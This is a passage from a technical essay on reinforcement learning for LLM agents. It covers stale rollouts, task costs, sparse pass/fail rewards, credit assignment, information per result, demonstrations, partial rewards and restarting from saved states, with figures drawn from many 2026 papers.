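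### Learning from an older version's attempts

The drawback of all this is stale data. If version 10 of a model generates a token and the developer uses it to train version 13, the token has a *staleness* of three. The textbook formula assumes that the current model made the attempt. An older version may have generated tokens that the current one would rarely generate, so the update can push the weights in a poor direction.

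A common correction weights each token by how much its probability has changed:

weight = p_new(token) / p_old(token)

If the old version of the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the token gets a weight of 1.5, the ratio of new to old. Very large weights can make training unstable, so developers usually limit them. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) capped the weight at 2 when training small models to repair software.

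The correction can't account for attempts that haven't finished. Short attempts finish first, so the early updates of an asynchronous run contain too many of them. Solar Open 2's developers generated several batches before the first update to give long attempts time to finish. They also excluded tokens that were too stale but kept the newer parts of the same attempt.

Allowing older data reduces waiting, but *ReFlow* (2026) notes that the benefit soon shrinks while the risk to training keeps growing. A finished attempt can also become stale while it waits in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this waiting from the time spent writing the attempt, and uses both to decide which attempts to reject. On mathematics problems, this filtering gave better results than using every attempt, and kept most of the time saved.

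Training on attempts from older versions of the model seems to do little damage when their age is moderately limited. Meituan allowed attempts up to three versions old, and DORA's rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training over 100 steps. Partial rollouts with the same limit ended with lower rewards.

A developer can also avoid waiting for a group of attempts at the same task by making only one. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each reward with the average for the whole batch instead of the task. A model with 30 billion weights trained stably for 1,450 updates on data eight versions old. With the same data and staleness, the method came within 0.5 points of a group-based one. Ruan and colleagues also used single attempts, but they reported only success rates during training, not results on separate tests.

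Making only one attempt at each task also raises the cost of building tasks. If each task costs $200 to build, the tasks for 64 attempts cost $12,800 when every attempt uses a different task, compared with $200 when all 64 use the same one. The developer can offset some of this cost by reusing each task later in training.

Some teams still prefer to wait. *WAR* (2026) points out that synchronous training is more stable and easier to debug and reproduce. Its approach is to make the synchronous system faster. Also, much of the evidence for tolerating stale data comes from mathematics, where attempts don't involve hours of tests or experiments.

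### Does expensive computing justify expensive tasks?

Mechanize used its estimate to argue that developers should pay more for tasks. Good tasks and computing are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. Erdil and colleagues argue that if a developer will spend $2,400 running a task, it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task that the model learns less from. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

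The company has a clear commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells tasks, and the post ends by recruiting software engineers to build them.

Part of the argument still holds, because checking for broken tasks is worth more when each task needs more computing. Suppose 10% of a batch of cheap tasks are broken and useless for training. If computing costs $2,400 per task, a check that catches every broken task saves an average of $240 per task in the batch, so it is worth up to that much. With 64 chat answers to each question and the same five runs, computing costs $2.40 per question, and the same check is worth up to 24 cents per question.

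But that is a reason to avoid bad tasks, and it doesn't show that spending on tasks should match spending on computing. The right amount depends on how much more a model learns from a more expensive task. If a $300 task teaches nearly as much as a $2,000 one, the cheaper task is the better buy even when running it costs $2,400. Mechanize gives no measurements of what models learn from tasks at different prices. Its estimate of the computing cost also depends heavily on the group size. With DeepSeek-R1's 16 attempts, the most worth paying for the check falls from $240 to $60.

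Prices in 2026 were somewhat lower than Mechanize predicted, with most of Barber and Denain's interviewees putting a task at no more than $2,000.

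## Learning from one score at the end of a long attempt

An attempt that costs $7.50 to run often produces only one reward, a pass or fail at the end. Such a reward is called *sparse*. The training program has to work out which of the model's many actions caused the result, a problem called *credit assignment*.

### One hundred actions and one result

Suppose an agent needs about 100 actions to move a shop's database to a new server. It copies everything correctly in the first 59, deletes the only good backup with the 60th, and uses the last 40 trying to recover. The final check fails, so the textbook formula makes all 100 actions less likely, including the 59 good ones. If another attempt succeeds after a pointless detour, the formula makes the detour more likely too. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, describe blaming useful actions in a failure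 and crediting redundant ones in a success as the two basic errors of passing the final reward back to every step.

Training on enough attempts corrects both errors, because useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures, but it can take many attempts. Suppose one choice matters, option A leads to success 40% of the time and option B 20%, and the model picks each equally often. In 16 attempts, eight with each option, there is about a 27% chance that B succeeds at least as often as A, in which case the update fails to favour A. With 200 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Luck also makes the model more or less likely to repeat what it did at the 99 other choices in the same attempts.

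### What a pass or fail can teach

The information in a result depends on how uncertain it was beforehand. For a task with pass rate p, the average information in one result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The average information from a pass/fail score reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a pass rate of 2%, it is about 0.14 bits. A success then provides 5.6 bits but happens on average once in 50 attempts, and each failure provides only 0.03 bits.

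Most current systems for training agents use *group-based* updates, such as the GRPO method behind DeepSeek-R1, which compare several attempts at the same task. Since identical scores teach nothing, a group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. For n independent attempts, the chance of this is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

where pⁿ is the chance that all succeed and (1 − p)ⁿ the chance that all fail.

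| Pass rate | Bits per result | Useful groups of 16 | Useful groups of 64 | Useful groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 56% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 2% | 6% | 12% |

These figures explain why the practitioners Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model solves once in 64 attempts on average gives a useful training signal in about 63% of groups of 64. At much lower success rates, the developer mostly pays for groups that give no signal.

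Even a useful group can produce a poor update when successes are rare. GRPO divides each push by the spread of the group's rewards, so a lone success among 64 attempts gets a push of 7.9 and each failure gets −0.13. The lucky attempt's actions, including its detours, therefore dominate the update. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Explore More, Drift Less* that this is why some earlier projects found hard tasks harmful and removed them.

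*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looked for the effect across many checkpoints of two training runs. Checkpoints with a larger share of problems with no correct attempt tended to perform worse. This is suggestive, but a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

### Bits per token

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from pre-training and from reinforcement learning. In pre-training, each token is one of 50,000 to 100,000 options, so finding out which one came next provides at most about 16 bits, and roughly 3 bits once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model writes more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem before it receives a score that provides at most one bit. Ord guesses that an agent writes a million tokens on a task that takes a person about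 an hour and a half. At that length, the most a model can learn per unit of computing is around a million times less than in pre-training.

The gap is even wider for the hard software task used earlier, which takes 500,000 tokens per attempt and has a 2% pass rate. The result provides 0.28 bits per million tokens, about ten million times less than 3 bits per token.

Pass-or-fail results also become less informative relative to example answers as the model gets weaker. Suppose the right answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000. Training on the answer itself provides 16.6 bits. Checking the model's own guess provides 0.00018 bits on average, because the guess was almost certain to be wrong. Examples are most informative when the model is least likely to give the right answer, while pass-or-fail results are most informative when it is right about half the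 time. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computing, a model that learned only from its own guesses would get very little information during most of its training.

Ord points out that a model may learn less than these ceilings in either kind of training. Partial marks could provide more bits per attempt. The bits also differ in value, because knowing whether a job succeeded is worth much more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Ord guesses that the shortage of bits makes the model's abilities narrower. Reinforcement learning can take a model very far in the tasks it trains on, as it did with DeepMind's Go player, but it produces fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with each larger pre-trained model.

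### Why it works anyway

R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold, even though its 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or less than 700 kilobytes. This suggests that the method gets enough information to learn from.

A plausible but speculative explanation is that pre-training tokens and pass/fail scores carry information about different things. Much of what a token reveals in pre-training concerns wording, such as whether the writer chose "big" or "large", and hardly any of it affects whether a program runs. A pass or fail carries very little information, but all of it concerns whether the task succeeded, so the updates aren't spread over thousands of unrelated details. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token generally works less well than reinforcement learning, though it should work better if the number of bits were what mattered.

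On this account, a few well-aimed bits can make a model use a skill it nearly has, but they can't teach it a language from scratch. Weak models should therefore gain more from examples than from their own results. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, provide a rough test. They trained two small models to repair software, with demonstrations from a much larger model, with reinforcement learning, or with one after the other. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

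| Training | Older model, 8 billion weights | Newer model, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11.2% | 53.2% |
| Demonstrations | 21.5% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.9% | 58.4% |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 24.4% | 59.9% |

Demonstrations added 10.3 points to the older model and reinforcement learning added 4.7. For the newer model, the two gains were about equal. That fits the explanation, but two models are a small sample, and only the newer one reasoned at length before acting.

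### A comparison carries one bit too

A human comparison of two answers also has only two outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. In practice it carries less because some labels are wrong. A label that is right 77% of the time provides about 0.22 bits.

But two of the Reddit summaries in OpenAI's summarising project together came to fewer than 100 tokens, so even a noisy comparison provided more than 0.002 bits per token. The software task above provides 0.00000028 bits per token, about 8,000 times less.

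The reward model makes the larger difference. It gives almost any two answers different scores, so a group of attempts nearly always includes some differences to learn from, even when all the attempts are bad. By contrast, a set of software tests that only reports pass or fail gives 64 failed repairs the same zero, whether the model being trained nearly succeeded or never opened the right file. The reward model can't add information about raters' preferences beyond the comparisons it learned from, but developers can reuse it to score many attempts.

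### When more attempts buy little

A long task usually needs many correct actions in a row. *E3-TIR* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, gives the simplest calculation: if a model gets each of T essential steps right with probability q, it completes the task with probability q^T. With a 50% chance at each of ten steps, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. For the 100-action task, at Mechanize's price of $7.50 per attempt, the calculation gives:

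| Reliability per action | Attempts that succeed | Useful groups of 64 | Average cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.2% | $282,000 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 32% | $1,270 |
| 99% | 37% | Nearly 100% | $20 |

Real agents can notice a mistake and undo it, so their success rates don't fall this steeply. Still, the price per success varies by a factor of nearly 14,000 across the rows, even though every attempt costs the same. A developer with the 90% model would gain very little from a bigger budget for attempts.

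GPT-4o was probably in a similar position in 2024. It failed 100 self-replication trials in a row, which a model with a 3% pass rate would do only about 5% of the time. Feedback on long tasks is expensive partly because environments and computing cost money, and partly because the model rarely succeeds. Early agents were therefore held back by a lack of competence as well as a lack of funding.

### Where the first successes come from

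Better base models helped most directly. In Hou and colleagues' comparison, the newer model started with a score nearly five times the older one's, though the two were almost the same size. Developers also add examples of agents doing tasks to the last part of pre-training, which raises the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins.

Demonstrations can do the same for a particular kind of task. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used TravelPlanner, a test in which a model searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then has to write an itinerary that meets every requirement. They had a DeepSeek model attempt 5,000 such requests and kept 1,198 successful attempts, averaging about nine searches each. Three smaller models imitated these, then practised on 1,000 new requests in groups of eight:

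| Weights | Untrained | After demonstrations | Useful groups of 8, at that average | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 44% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 12.2% | 65% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% | 19.7% | 83% | 62.8% |

The shares of useful groups were calculated as if every request were equally hard, so the true shares were lower. Without the demonstrations, less than 1% of the largest model's groups would have been useful under a pass-or-fail reward. Reinforcement learning added more points than the demonstrations did, but it needed the demonstrations to get started.

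Imitation needs only one good attempt per task, whereas group-based training needs several attempts that differ. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer imitation, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

Copying another model is possible only once some model can do the task. Until then, people have to supply the examples, as contractors did for WebGPT. If an engineer charges $100 an hour, 1,200 demonstrations of an eight-hour job cost about $960,000, which a large company could afford.

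Including easier tasks is the other way to help a model learn the hardest ones. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a good collection might include tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because practice on the easier ones makes the hardest learnable later. Hou and colleagues saw some of this effect when the older model, after ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixed set, solved 8.1% of the training tasks it had failed at the start.

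Learning from failures alone is harder to demonstrate. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a small model trained on reviews it wrote of its own failed attempts. Before training, it failed all 64 attempts at each of two software tasks. After 40 updates, it solved them 1.75% and 3.29% of the time. But a model with a true pass rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about 32% of the time, so the initial pass rate may not have been zero.

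A reasonable pass rate doesn't guarantee progress either. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports on a web agent that had already learned from demonstrations. On the tasks it solved between 20% and 80% of the time, the best reinforcement learning run raised its success rate from 37.1% to 42.9%, which could have been chance. Larger updates made the agent worse, and the largest reduced its success rate to zero. The test had only 11 tasks, so it could have missed a modest gain.

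### Scoring the steps

A developer can also make the reward less sparse. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that this is the usual response in both training and testing. They warn that if training and testing use the same assumptions about what counts as progress, the tests won't reveal when those assumptions are wrong.

Huo and colleagues score each step using the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores, the reply "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You pick up ..." counts for it. A run of actions without progress also counts against the latest one. The scores only scale how much of the final reward each action receives. This method costs almost nothing, but it relies on replies that reveal progress, which a code repository seldom provides.

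Partial marks for the finished product made little difference to travel planning. Wu and colleagues compared a pass-or-fail reward with one that also counted each requirement met, and with a curriculum that moved from partial marks to pass or fail. The curriculum was best for the two smaller models, by 1.1 and 3.3 points over pass or fail. For the largest model, partial marks were best by 1.9 points and the curriculum was worst. All these models had already learned from demonstrations, so none of them started from zero. Partial marks produced the best travel planner, but its average on seven unrelated question-answering tests fell from 41.9% to 36.7%, which fits Ord's worry about narrowness.

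Hints make the task easier and leave the reward unchanged. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) had the environment suggest actions early in training, such as entering the laboratory to look for equipment, and then switched to fuller descriptions of the situation. When the models were tested without hints, the average gain over ordinary training was 2.82 points across two models and three training methods. Some abilities got worse, however. On requests that lacked essential information, one model's score fell from 41% to 34%, perhaps because it had learned from the hints to continue when it should have asked for the missing information.

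### Starting from the middle of an attempt

If an agent goes wrong at action 60, the first 59 actions may be worth keeping. Several methods from autumn 2026 save the state of the environment during an attempt, return to a promising point and continue differently from there.

Hou and colleagues do this only when every attempt in a group has failed. In one of their cases, Dask, a data-processing program, crashed when it saved an empty table. In the failed attempt they chose, the model had fixed the reported example but not the underlying function. The repair passed 471 existing tests and one of the two new ones.

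1. A larger model read the attempt and the test results, and chose to restart after the 20th turn, before the first edit.
2. It wrote three short continuations from that point.
3. The small model took over after each one and tried to finish the job three times. It succeeded zero, one and three times.
4. The training program dropped the first continuation and trained the small model to imitate the other two, with weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

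Having the small model finish the task shows whether it can use the help, which a correct solution written entirely by the larger model wouldn't show. After this training, the small model solved 18.9% of the tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. About 70% of the rescue attempts still produced no success, and each one can require nine extra continuations from the small model. *VH-GPO* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a teacher recovers from a saved state and hands over at the earliest point where the student can finish.

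*SERO* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has an expert program finish the task from the saved state. The model learns from every expert action, but later actions count for less if the model would have been unlikely to follow the earlier ones. If it matches the first two actions with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, these are multiplied together to give the third a weight of 0.45. Training on only the first corrected action lowered success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 88.0% to 83.9%, whereas the full method raised it to 91.7%. A correction seems to help little if the model hasn't learned what to do next. The method needs an expert that can already solve the task, such as ALFWorld's built-in planner.

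Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, use the model's own successes. When an attempt reaches a situation that a successful attempt also passed through, and the two choose different actions, the system starts a branch with the successful one's action. On average, this raises the chance of success by

variance of the actions' success rates / average success rate

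Suppose the model is equally likely to pick either of two actions, one that succeeds 10% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time. The average success rate is 0.2 and the variance is 0.01, so copying the action from a successful attempt adds 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, which raises the success rate to 0.25. This method needs at least one success to copy, so it can make rare successes more common but can't produce the first one.

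| Method | Test and model size | Comparison | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corrections (Hou and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified, older 8 billion | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| Short corrections (Hou and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified, newer 9 billion | 58.4% | 61.2% |
| Expert continuations (Rong and colleagues) | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks, 7 billion | 76.3% | 87.5% |
| The same, added to a stronger training method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks, 7 billion | 90.9% | 91.4% |
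| Branches from own successes (Zhao and colleagues) | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 93.8% |
| Scores from the environment's replies (Huo and colleagues) | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.3% | 96.0% |

The methods gain most over the weakest baselines. Small differences between the methods mean little, because plain GRPO, the baseline in the last two rows, scored 77.6% in one paper and 83.3% in the other with the same 7-billion-weight model. ALFWorld attempts also stop after about 50 short actions, which makes them far shorter than a day of engineering work.

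### When the final result is enough

Pu and colleagues argue that most of these additions compensate for running too few attempts. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps and hidden tests check the outcome. The model received no demonstrations or partial marks. It made 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per update, and the team kept the hardest tasks. When the model passes a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts is useful only 34% of the time, while a group of 32 is useful about 81% of the time.

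The average score rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. The original model solved 58.9% of the tasks when given four attempts at each, fewer than the trained model solved with one, so training improved the results more than three extra attempts did.

The team then retrained the model with one setting changed at a time. Cutting each group to eight attempts lowered the score by 16.4 points, though this also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter. Splitting each batch into two updates, which made the data for the second slightly stale, lowered it by 17.4 points. This did far more harm than Meituan found with attempts several versions old, perhaps because Pu and colleagues reused the same 90 tasks at every update. Removing the hardest tasks lowered the score by 6.0 points, and adding partial marks lowered it by only 1.8. Each figure comes from a single run.

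Training on the same principles, with groups of 16 attempts, raised a 9-billion-weight model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%. Failed attempts scored 0, or −0.2 if they produced no testable repair, so the model could still learn from score differences in some groups with no successes.

These models could learn from final results alone partly because they started with some competence. Under the shorter limits used in training, the AppWorld model already solved 22.8% of the test tasks, and groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten updates. Training also took 259,200 attempts. These would cost at most about $124,000 at up to 32,000 tokens each and Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens. The same number of attempts would cost about $1.9 million if each used the 500,000 tokens Mechanize assumed for a hard software task.
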